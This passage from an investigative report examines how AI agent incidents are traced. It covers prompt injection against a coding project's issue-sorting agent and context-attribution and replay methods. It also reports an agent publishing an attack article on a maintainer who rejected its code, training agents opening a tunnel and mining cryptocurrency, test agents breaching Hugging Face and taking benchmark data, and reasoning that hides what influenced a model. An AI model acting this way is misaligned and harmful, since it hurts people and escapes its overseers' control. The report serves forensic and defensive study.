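| Build logs | From 31 January to 3 February, builds failed in a way typical of a known attack tool |
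| Registry of published packages | The unauthorised release appeared at 11:26 UTC on 17 February |
| Cline's message to Khan | The release used a publishing token that Cline had meant to revoke on 9 February, when it deleted the wrong one |

The attacker could not have learned of the flaw from Khan's public post, because the issue was opened twelve days earlier. Khan published the post on 9 February, after Cline failed to answer his reports. Bargury concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test copy of the repository, which had been public and contained very similar text. The AI Incident Database quotes a statement in which Khan denied testing on Cline's own repository.

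Neither investigator had a transcript of the agent's run on 28 January. In Khan's copy of the repository, the agent followed his planted instruction in every attempt, which shows that the method could work. Even so, on 9 February Khan described the issue-sorting agent as only the most obvious way in. The recovered issue later made that explanation much stronger, because it shows that somebody tried this method on the real repository three days before the strange failures began. But we can still only infer that the agent obeyed. A list of the commands it ran that night would have been direct evidence.

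### Context traceback

When an agent has read hundreds of pages, an investigator needs to find the passages worth testing. Context traceback searches a model's input for the passages that contributed most to a particular output. The obvious method is to remove one passage at a time and measure how much less probable the output becomes, but *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails if an attacker plants the same instruction twice. When the investigator removes either copy, the other still causes the output, so neither appears to have contributed.

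Testing each passage alone has the opposite weakness, because it misses passages that work only together. For example, one passage might state Bob's favourite phrase and another might contain an instruction to output it. Shapley values, from game theory, can handle both situations. The investigator adds passages to the prompt in many random orders and averages how much each one raises the probability of the output. This is very slow with hundreds of passages.

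TracLLM reduces the work by searching in stages:

1. Divide the input into a few groups of passages.
2. Score each group by how much it contributes to the output.
3. Keep the five highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and score them again, until each group is a single passage.

With 200 passages, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes about six rounds, each with at most ten groups. TracLLM can score the groups by several methods, including Shapley values, and keeps each passage's highest score.

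To test it, Wang and colleagues used 300 long documents and planted an instruction to give a wrong answer five times in each. They divided the documents into 100-word passages and had each method flag five. These are the results for the documents taken from Wikipedia, including those for AttnTrace, a later method from the same group:

| Method | Flagged passages that were planted | Planted passages found | Time per case |
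|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 seconds |
| Test each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 seconds |
| Shapley values | 68% | 55% | 456 seconds |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 seconds |

Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM here because each copy of the instruction could work by itself. When the researchers planted two texts that worked only together, testing each passage alone found 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%.

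AttnTrace is faster because it uses attention weights, numbers inside a model that indicate how strongly each piece of the input affects each piece of the output. It averages the five highest weights in each passage and repeats this on 30 random selections of passages, so that similar planted texts are less likely to lower one another's scores. Outsiders cannot see the attention weights of commercial models, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to analyse GPT-5's answers. AttnTrace found 92% of the planted passages. Removing the passages it flagged cut the rate of wrong answers from 60% to zero. This is better evidence than the scores because it shows what GPT-5 did without those passages.

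Both methods flag as many passages as the user requests, even if none of them caused the output. When Wang and colleagues planted only one instruction, TracLLM's five flagged passages nearly always included it, but most of the others were flagged wrongly. A model may also act on something it learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends TracLLM to estimate how much of an output came from the prompt and how much from training.

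Tracing an action to its source is even harder in long agent runs. An agent might read the planted ticket, write itself a plan and send the email ten steps later, so a single search back from the email may stop at the plan. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) repeats the search from each of the agent's own messages until it reaches text that came from elsewhere. If that text is a tool result, the search continues from the call that fetched it, which would also help explain why the agent opened the ticket. On conversations from a customer-service benchmark, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. Language models produced the reference answers, though people checked a sample.

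One action can also have several sources. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, an airline's agent cancels a booking because of company policy, but the booking number comes from the customer. The investigator therefore has to specify which part of the action to trace. When given a specific part to trace, the paper's system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model tested. That is accurate enough to help an investigator choose what to examine, but not to decide who was responsible. According to the paper, these traces also do not establish what caused the action inside the model.

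### Causal replay

Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that restores an agent's run to a chosen step, makes one change and lets the agent continue from there. The change can be to a tool result, the prompt, the agent's action or the model itself. Because a model's choices vary, the program repeats the replay many times and reports how often the harmful outcome occurs. The investigator can also change nothing and have the model decide again, to see how much the outcome depended on chance at that step.

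This last test can wrongly implicate an early, harmless decision. When the agent makes that decision again, it also makes all the later ones again, so the outcome may change even though the early step was irrelevant. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a fresh decision still measurably changes the outcome. In his example, a support agent reads a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The rule selects the decision to give the refund, since the command that issued it only carried out that decision.

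Shah tested the method on small simulated processes whose causes he had built in, and it correctly identified those causes. This shows that the calculations work, but it doesn't show how well replay performs on real incidents.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could diagnose failed agent runs in a simulated online shop. Each model replaced one action in a failed run. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and, as a control, five times from its own original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so a diagnosis gets no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. On 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. A strong model did 17.1 points worse when it had to replace the last step instead of choosing which step to replace, so the final action is often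 the wrong one to replace.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work without revealing the original cause. Blocking all outgoing email would have kept the customer list safe no matter what prompted the agent to send it. To test whether the ticket prompted the agent, the investigator should change only the ticket.

Researchers can also intervene inside an open-weight model. Yu and colleagues copied the model's internal state at one layer from hijacked runs into matching runs where the agent had resisted. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal 65.4% of the time, compared with about 6% after random changes. This helps locate where in the model the choice forms. But the copied state contains everything that differed between the two runs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a particular passage.

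### The probability of necessity

Replays with and without the ticket give two rates. Let p1 be the rate at which the agent sends the email when the ticket is in the prompt, and p0 the rate when it is not. The probability of necessity, a term from Judea Pearl's work on causation, is the probability that the agent would not have sent the email without the ticket, given that it read the ticket and did send the email:

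probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose the agent sends the email in 40 of 50 runs with the ticket and in 2 of 50 without it. Then p1 is 0.80, p0 is 0.04 and the result is (0.80 − 0.04) / 0.80 = 0.95. About 2 of every 40 emails sent with the ticket present would probably have been sent without it.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The two sets of runs differ only in the ticket. The investigator can arrange this, which is the great advantage of replay over comparing old logs.
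- The replays resemble the original run closely enough for their rates to apply to it.
- The ticket never stops an email that the agent would otherwise have sent. This could fail if a clumsy planted instruction made the model more cautious. The formula then gives a minimum, so the true figure in this example would be between 0.95 and 1.

Fifty runs also leave some uncertainty. If we use the ends of the 95% ranges for both rates, the result could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. The calculation also assumes that the agent sent the email. If an employee sent it from the same account, the agent's response to the ticket is irrelevant.

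Even a probability close to 1 would not show that a passage hijacked the agent. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The transfer could not happen without that tool result, but the user authorised it. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result without changing the action. This shifted a measure of outside influence towards "attack" in all 24 cases, and on average shifted it further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

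*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that weakens the control outside text has over the agent and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For an investigation, a better test is to give the agent a ticket with the same facts but without the planted instruction. The investigator then has to check whether the user had asked for anything that would justify the email.

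### When replay is difficult or misleading

The model may have changed since the incident, or the provider may have withdrawn it. Replays on a successor measure only the successor's behavior. The same kind of planted text worked on one model 38% of the time and on another 86% of the time, so a low rate on a new model is weak evidence about the old one. Runs on the original model also vary, partly because of how servers group requests, so Shah reports how often a replay repeats the recorded actions. If the replays differ from the transcript before the agent reads the ticket, the investigator should doubt the rates calculated from them.

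The saved records may not include the full prompt, which causes a similar problem. For example, a lost memory note may have told the agent to send customer lists to auditors on request. Replays without that note could make the ticket look less effective than it was, or hide that the agent would have sent the email even without the ticket.

The replay must also reproduce the agent's surroundings. Canale and Soulis could check that every restored tool result was identical to the original because their shop was a simulation. In a real company, the database will have changed, and a replay with live tools might send the customer list again. Investigators can substitute recorded results, but only until the agent makes a call it did not make originally. *CausalFlow* (2026), a related method, runs the steps again where it can and otherwise predicts what would have happened, in which case the conclusion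 depends partly on the prediction's accuracy.

Testing the cause of a rare action requires many runs. If the ticket triggers the email only 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance of seeing no emails in 50 replays, so that result would not rule out the ticket as the cause. If the agent sends the email in 2% of runs with the ticket and 0.1% without it, the probability of necessity is still 0.95, but measuring such low rates would take thousands of runs. Starting each replay just before the decision may produce the email more often, but the replay would still include any plan the agent had already made because of the ticket. With an open-weight model, an investigator can calculate the probability of the recorded email directly, much as TracLLM does for answers.

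If two causes would each have been enough, testing them one at a time can clear both. Suppose the agent read two tickets, A and B, with similar instructions:

| Tickets left in the prompt | Emails in 50 runs if either ticket is enough | Emails in 50 runs if the agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 40 |
| Only A | 40 | 2 |
| Only B | 40 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

If either ticket is enough to cause the action, removing just one makes no difference, so each has a probability of necessity of zero, while the pair has 0.95. If the agent needs both tickets, each scores 0.95. These scores cannot be shares of responsibility, because they add up to more than 1. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the effect in such cases. In a simulated failure that required two bad steps, those steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received almost nothing. An investigator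 who finds several suspicious passages should therefore test them together as well as separately.

### What the model's stated reasoning is worth

Reading the model's reasoning takes much less work than running hundreds of replays. If the model wrote "the ticket asks me to send the customer list" just before sending the email, an investigator might see no need for further tests.

Researchers have tested such statements by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In a typical version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model first answers a question normally. The researchers then add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. Because they know the hint changed the answer, they can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

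A model's written reasoning often fails to mention a hint that influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic, reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint only 25% of the time. It also cites a 2026 experiment on models' internal activity, which found that they sometimes settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning as if still deciding. *Lie to Me* (2026), however, describes a study in which three reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than models without separate reasoning, though the study used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people.

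*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. It also warns against relying on keyword searches, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. The first point is a fair defence of the reasoning as an account of how the model worked out its answer, but it does not help an investigator much, since the omitted influence may be the planted text.

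A mention of the planted text is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that a model mentions a planted ticket in 25% of the runs where the ticket influenced it, and in 2% of the runs where it read the ticket but acted for another reason. A mention then multiplies the odds that the ticket influenced the model by 12.5, while the lack of one divides them by only about 1.3.

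These rates may not carry over to agents, which often have to write out plans to complete long tasks. The transcript may also contain only a summary of the reasoning, and an attacker can try to influence what the model discloses. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the texts behind its answers, it found 88% of the planted texts in one dataset. After they added an instruction not to cite those texts, it found only 50%. An investigator has good reason to test the ticket first if the reasoning mentions it, but shouldn't leave it out of the replays just because the reasoning doesn't.

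## The MJ Rathbun article, and whether an agent or a person was behind it

An investigator may have neither the transcript of a stranger's agent nor the means to replay its run. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, had neither in February 2026. An article attacking him had appeared on an AI agent's website, and he could examine only what the agent had done in public.

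### The refusal and the article

The agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, used the name MJ Rathbun. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) noted signs that the agent ran on OpenClaw, including a row of crustacean emoji in its profile. The account proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster, in response to a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project reserved such tasks for people learning to contribute.

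An article titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" then appeared on the agent's site, and the account posted a link to it under the closed proposal. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice, and of hypocrisy because he had made similar speed improvements himself. An apology followed.

Another post on the site, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), places the attack two hours after the proposal. It lists the commands used to look up Shambaugh's past work and publish the article, as well as small mistakes, such as a wrong link that had to be deleted and reposted. GitHub's records could confirm some of this. The post mentions no message from an operator, but a model's summary of its own work could easily leave one out.

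### Three explanations and the evidence for them

In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh compares three explanations and gives his odds for each:

- The agent wrote and published the article without the operator requesting, reviewing or approving it (75%).
- The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).
- A person posed as an agent, and either wrote the article or got it from a chatbot (5%).

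The evidence is much better at separating the third explanation from the other two than at separating the first from the second.

| Evidence | Agent, or a person posing as one? | Unprompted, or requested? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Strong evidence that an agent was running | Almost none |
| Speed and style of the posts | Strong against a person writing by hand, weak against one using a chatbot | Almost none |
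| The agent's personality file | Weak | Moderate for unprompted, if the file is genuine |
| The operator's statement | Moderate for an agent | Weak for unprompted |
| The agent's comment about later guidance | Weak | Weak for unprompted |
| An apology and no further attacks | Almost none | Weak for unprompted |

### What the timing shows

With help from a reader, Shambaugh collected the account's public GitHub activity. An earlier post on The Shamblog reports that the activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the article appeared eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand, so the pattern is strong evidence that software was running the account. But the pattern would look the same if a person had told the agent to "write something about this man", or had added the article by hand while the agent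 did everything else.

The hour of publication could be more useful evidence if outsiders knew where the operator lived, because somebody who was asleep could not have asked for the article after the refusal. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. He also tried to analyse the account's activity by time of day but learned little, because the agent was often replying to other people and the results probably reflected when American users were awake.

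Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, turned regular timing into a measure. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, most of which run on OpenClaw. Its instructions tell them to check the site every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it would disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

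Gaps between posts of 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.04. Gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 14 hours and 90 minutes also average 4 hours, but their coefficient is about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

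Li had no posts of known origin, so Li couldn't calculate an error rate. The study's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a person to log it in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. This fits with their operators paying close attention, but it doesn't show that those operators had prompted any particular post. An agent might also post irregularly because its server failed or it found nothing worth posting about, and an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals.

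The study found that 54% of those 9,838 agents had irregular timing. Shambaugh miscites this as an estimate that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. The figure includes agents whose operators only prompted them now and then, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often a person poses as an agent.

### Writing style and the personality file

The posts on the agent's site had many marks of machine writing, such as heavy use of bold type and lists. The attack also contained invented facts, and Shambaugh judged that a person working by hand could not have done the research and written two posts of about 1,000 words each so quickly. The operator's later statement, by contrast, rambled and contained spelling mistakes. It also used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that somebody wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

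These differences are good evidence that a model wrote the article and a person wrote the statement. They don't help us decide whether the person asked for the article, because the model's prose would look much the same either way.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you," along with one not to be an asshole. An agent with these instructions seems more likely to attack a critic unprompted than one with OpenClaw's standard file, which makes the first explanation more believable. But the operator could have changed the file before releasing it. The agent had published a matching copy, without the last few lines, but on a site the operator could also edit, so that copy is hardly an independent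 check.

Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear who made it aggressive. In one version of Shambaugh's first explanation, the operator wrote the combative lines. In the other, the agent added them over time, following an invitation in OpenClaw's standard file to make such changes. Mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a person. Other lines read as if a model wrote them, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which could have settled the question.

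An investigator could replay the agent's run with and without the combative lines to see how much the file mattered. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so the investigator would first need to know which one wrote the article.

### The operator's own account

About a week after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. They said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set up its own scheduled tasks and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on GitHub, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh and said they had not read the article before it was published.

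Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The test is sensible, but it proves only that the person controls the account. An operator who had ordered the attack would pass it as easily as one who had not.

The denial is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of operators who had not asked for such an article would deny asking for it, and so would 80% of those who had. The denial would then raise the odds that the operator did not ask for the article by a factor of only about 1.2. The operator also admitted telling the agent to answer critics without asking first, and leaving it running for six days after the attack. These admissions deserve more weight, because somebody inventing an excuse would have less reason to include them.

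The operator almost certainly left out the word "not" when writing "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" in the statement. Taken literally, the sentence is a confession, but it comes between two denials.

A comment from the agent's account gives some support to the operator's version, because it says guidance about arguing with maintainers came after the incident. But the operator claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" in response to the complaints, while the comment quotes advice to work things out with maintainers and not to "waste tokens arguing". The agent may have made up the quotation, or the operator may have left out a message. The comment also says that the agent deployed itself, and Shambaugh gave it little weight.

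The operator's behaviour doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Somebody who wanted to stir up trouble would probably have followed the first attack with others, and there were none. But somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading online, which gave a possible motive for staging the attack. Shambaugh thought the coin's creator was probably an unconnected opportunist.

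### The objections

In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right about the choice between the first two explanations. Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20 rest mainly on the operator's word, an unverified file and his sense of how such agents behave. His 5% estimate for a person posing as an agent has much better support.

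Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*, which appeared before the operator came forward, argued that somebody had directed the agent to produce overblown blog posts. It cited a post called "Today's Topic", a template with blanks such as "Today I learned about [topic]". The template suggests that the agent had a set style for its posts, but the agent might have written the template itself, and the template contains no instruction to attack anyone.

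Gizmodo's account and Shambaugh's differ less than they seem to. If the operator told the agent to blog often and to answer critics as it liked, those instructions would naturally lead to an article about the refusal, but not to a personal attack. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the article would then be an action derived from an ambiguous instruction, neither "unprompted" nor "requested".

A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as Évelyne suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent and had taken the refusal personally. Her evidence was that the article's tone differed sharply from the agent's other posts. But the tone could also have changed because the article was about a refusal rather than a bug fix, or because the agent was running on a different model.

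None of the three explanations involves an intruder. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenClaw servers were open to the internet, and that anyone who got into one could insert messages into its agent's conversations. There is no sign that this happened to Rathbun. Rathbun had also spent time on Moltbook, where it could have read planted text.

### The records that would have settled it

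The best evidence would have been the transcript of the two hours between the proposal and the article. It would have shown any message asking for an attack, what the agent had read, and probably any edits the agent had made to its personality file. But the operator could have edited the transcript before handing it over.

The model provider's records would be harder to tamper with. Each call to the model includes the whole prompt, so a single call logged just before the article appeared could contain the operator's recent messages, the personality file and Shambaugh's refusal. If that call contained no request for an attack, and the software had not shortened the conversation, the second explanation would be much less likely. But an intruder's message could look like the operator's, so the investigator would also need to know where the messages came from.

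Shambaugh could not ask for these records, because he didn't know which provider to approach or whose account to name. The operator said that switching between providers had kept any one company from seeing everything the agent did.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find the account. The victim can see what an agent does but not who pays for its model, while the provider can see the account but not the harm. Without a common method the two sides have to find each other, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after an intrusion in 2026. The proposed protocol connects them with a marker, or "canary", and has four steps:

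1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts a marker in something the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the text its models received in that window.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend an account, or pass the result to the authorised body for investigation.

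The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. When the operator did not filter the agent's input, the search found every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier placed in a server's response. Ordinary processing can still remove a marker, such as when software summarises a web page before the model sees it. Markers in file names and visible text survived better than those in hidden parts of a page.

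An operator who wants to stay hidden can have another program reword everything the agent reads, which destroys exact strings. For this case, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Because each property is common, the authorised body secretly picks several from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The researchers tested five properties at a time with no evasion, with general rewording, and with rewriting by a program that knew the whole list but not which properties had been picked.

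| Setting | Properties required | Found, no evasion | Found, general rewording | Found, targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to an innocent account holder. If 10,000 conversations are under way in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches and at most one true match. A stricter test, requiring six of nine properties, cuts the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. A match is therefore a lead to check, and Chocron and colleagues want the provider to review requests before acting on them. A second marker, placed later, could narrow the list, unless the same innocent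 sessions tended to match both times.

An operator who knew the method could evade it by dropping every conversation that contained six or more properties from the full list, but would also lose 84% of ordinary conversations.

The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, not a provider's real traffic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method needs a provider that keeps searchable logs linked to accounts and cooperates honestly. The authorised body also has to place the marker where the agent will read it and know roughly when the agent did so. The method doesn't work on an agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware.

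Rathbun would have been fairly easy to reach with a random code. It regularly checked GitHub for mentions of its name, and nothing suggests that the operator filtered what it read, so a reply containing the code might have been enough. But the reply would have been public. Shambaugh was asking several chatbots to research the affair, and anyone who did the same during the time window could have sent the code to a provider from their own account. The provider would therefore need to check which of the matching sessions had also written the agent's next comment.

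A marker placed after the attack might also have led to a provider other than the one whose model wrote the article. But Chocron and colleagues count any long passage as a marker if no other session in the window contains it. Shambaugh's refusal might have qualified, and if the provider still had the logs, searching them for the refusal could have led to the session that produced the article.

That search would have identified an account, which might belong to the operator, an employer or somebody whose credentials the operator had stolen. The match alone would not show whether the account holder wanted the attack. Somebody would have to read the operator's messages in the session to find that out, and under the protocol those messages stay with the provider unless it chooses or is legally required to release them.

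## Two intrusions traced to laboratories' own agents

In two cases, the model's developer was also running the agent that carried out the intrusion, so it already had the transcripts and account records that Shambaugh could not get. Neither developer suspected its own agent at first.

### Firewall alerts on Alibaba's training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, introduces ROME, an open-source model made for agent work. To produce its training data, the team had agents attempt a huge number of practice tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of forbidden traffic from the training servers. Some of it probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

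The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which an agent was calling tools and running code. According to the model logs, the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. None of the prompts contained instructions to mine or to open the tunnel that the agent created to an outside address. Someone elsewhere could have used that connection to control the server.

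### What the matching times prove

Such a match is stronger evidence the less likely it is to happen by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents run code on one server 15% of the time and that the firewall raises five alerts about that server. If the alerts were unrelated to the agents, the probability that all five would come while agents were running code is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000.

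But the team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. If the team counted a match with any agent on any server, and some agent was running code 99% of the time, five unrelated alerts would all match with a probability of 0.95. The paper mentions "specific episodes", which suggests the team made a narrower comparison. It doesn't give the number of alerts, how many matched, or how many similar episodes passed without an alert.

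If the comparison was narrow, it is strong evidence against an independent intruder, who would have had no reason to be active only during those episodes. The irregular timing is also evidence against a forgotten scheduled job. The team's first suspicion, a misconfiguration, could still be right along with its final conclusion, because faulty rules can let traffic out but something else has to send it.

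In a LessWrong discussion started by sfv, a commenter suggested that the agent might have installed a software package containing someone else's malicious code. The traffic would then coincide with the agent's tool calls just as closely, so the timing gives almost no reason to prefer the team's explanation to this one (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The commenter pointed out that a tunnel into Alibaba's cloud is almost useless to an agent already inside it, but very useful to an outsider. This is a reasonable argument, though agents sometimes take steps that don't help them.

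The model logs could show whether the model wrote the command that opened the tunnel, because the command would then appear in its output. If the output contains only a command to install a package, someone would need to examine the package, as analysts did for the employee whose computer visited pornographic sites by itself. The mining software's settings could also help, since they normally include an address for the proceeds, which might already be linked to known malware. *Let It Flow* reports neither the commands nor the address.

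It is also unclear which model was responsible. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developers' software adjusts it according to its scores. But the account appears in a section on collecting example runs, for which the team used several models, so one of those, rather than ROME, may have produced the traffic. Axios brought the story to a wider audience in March with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a headline that omits these doubts.

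### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model the agent used or who was behind it. It had reported the incident to law enforcement.

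The intruder had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, from a constantly changing set of short-lived sandboxes. A person typing could not work that fast, but an ordinary attack script could. The way the intruder adapted is better evidence of an agent. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, in which skybrian posted passages from Hugging Face's later timeline, describes how the intruder rebuilt its tools in each new sandbox, switched channels when defenders blocked one, and returned to earlier leads. A script can do only what its author planned for, and a team of people could not have adapted at that speed.

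Hugging Face also thought the agent's software was based on a harness for security research. In hindsight this was a clue, but criminals use security researchers' tools too.

Hugging Face suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model that somebody had "jailbroken" (tricked into ignoring its restrictions) or an open-weight model that had no restrictions. Either way, it reasoned, the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". Hugging Face did not mention a third possibility, that a laboratory was testing its own model with the safeguards off, although this would also fit that description. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities.

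The data the agent took could have suggested that an explanation was missing. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. An agent trying to cheat on the test would have wanted those datasets, whereas a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would probably have wanted something else. This evidence was not conclusive, because the agents also copied private source code, which a thief would obviously value.

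Fortune (2026) quotes Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result. This is weaker evidence of an agent, because a careful human attacker might have done the same to avoid detection.

### Why an outside attacker seemed likely

Hugging Face said the break-in matched the "agentic attacker" that the security industry had been predicting. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier, well-known case in which a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

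Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to attack or the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

Anthropic gives two signs of this autonomy. At its peak, the group sent Claude several requests a second. Far more data also went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a reader. Both are good evidence of automation, but a figure of 80 or 90% can't be calculated from either, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the work. In the example above, people account for between about 1% and 14% of the time, depending on which ends of the ranges apply. Anthropic also doesn't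 publish its reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state.

Anthropic could see the operators' prompts and approvals, but victims would see little difference between a campaign with occasional human approvals and one with no human direction. The speed and persistence that Hugging Face observed were therefore weak evidence of whether the intrusion came from a state-linked group or from a laboratory's test that had gone wrong.

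That left the prior odds, which strongly favoured an outsider. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a laboratory's own agent still belonged on the list of possible explanations, because *Let It Flow*, which had been public for months by then, had reported a developer's own agents causing what looked like an intrusion.

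OpenAI overlooked the same possibility, although it had much better information. Its staff had linked suspicious activity around an internal server to ExploitGym. A week later, on 5 July, they found that somebody had taken administrator control of that server, which supplied software packages to test machines. Yet when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

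### How the two companies' evidence met

On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began shutting the test down. They did not yet have evidence linking it to Hugging Face.

The investigation led to an account on a storage service run by another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had kept stolen data and tools in this account. The files that OpenAI preserved from it included Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It also said that its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day.

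Willison (2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave in August in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. He says the company realised what had happened when it learned that the credentials no longer worked. However, the credentials were the weakest of the three matches.

| Match | How it could have been a coincidence |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face had already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found | The agents used some credentials that were already public, so an unrelated intruder could have taken the same ones. Hugging Face was also replacing others as a precaution |
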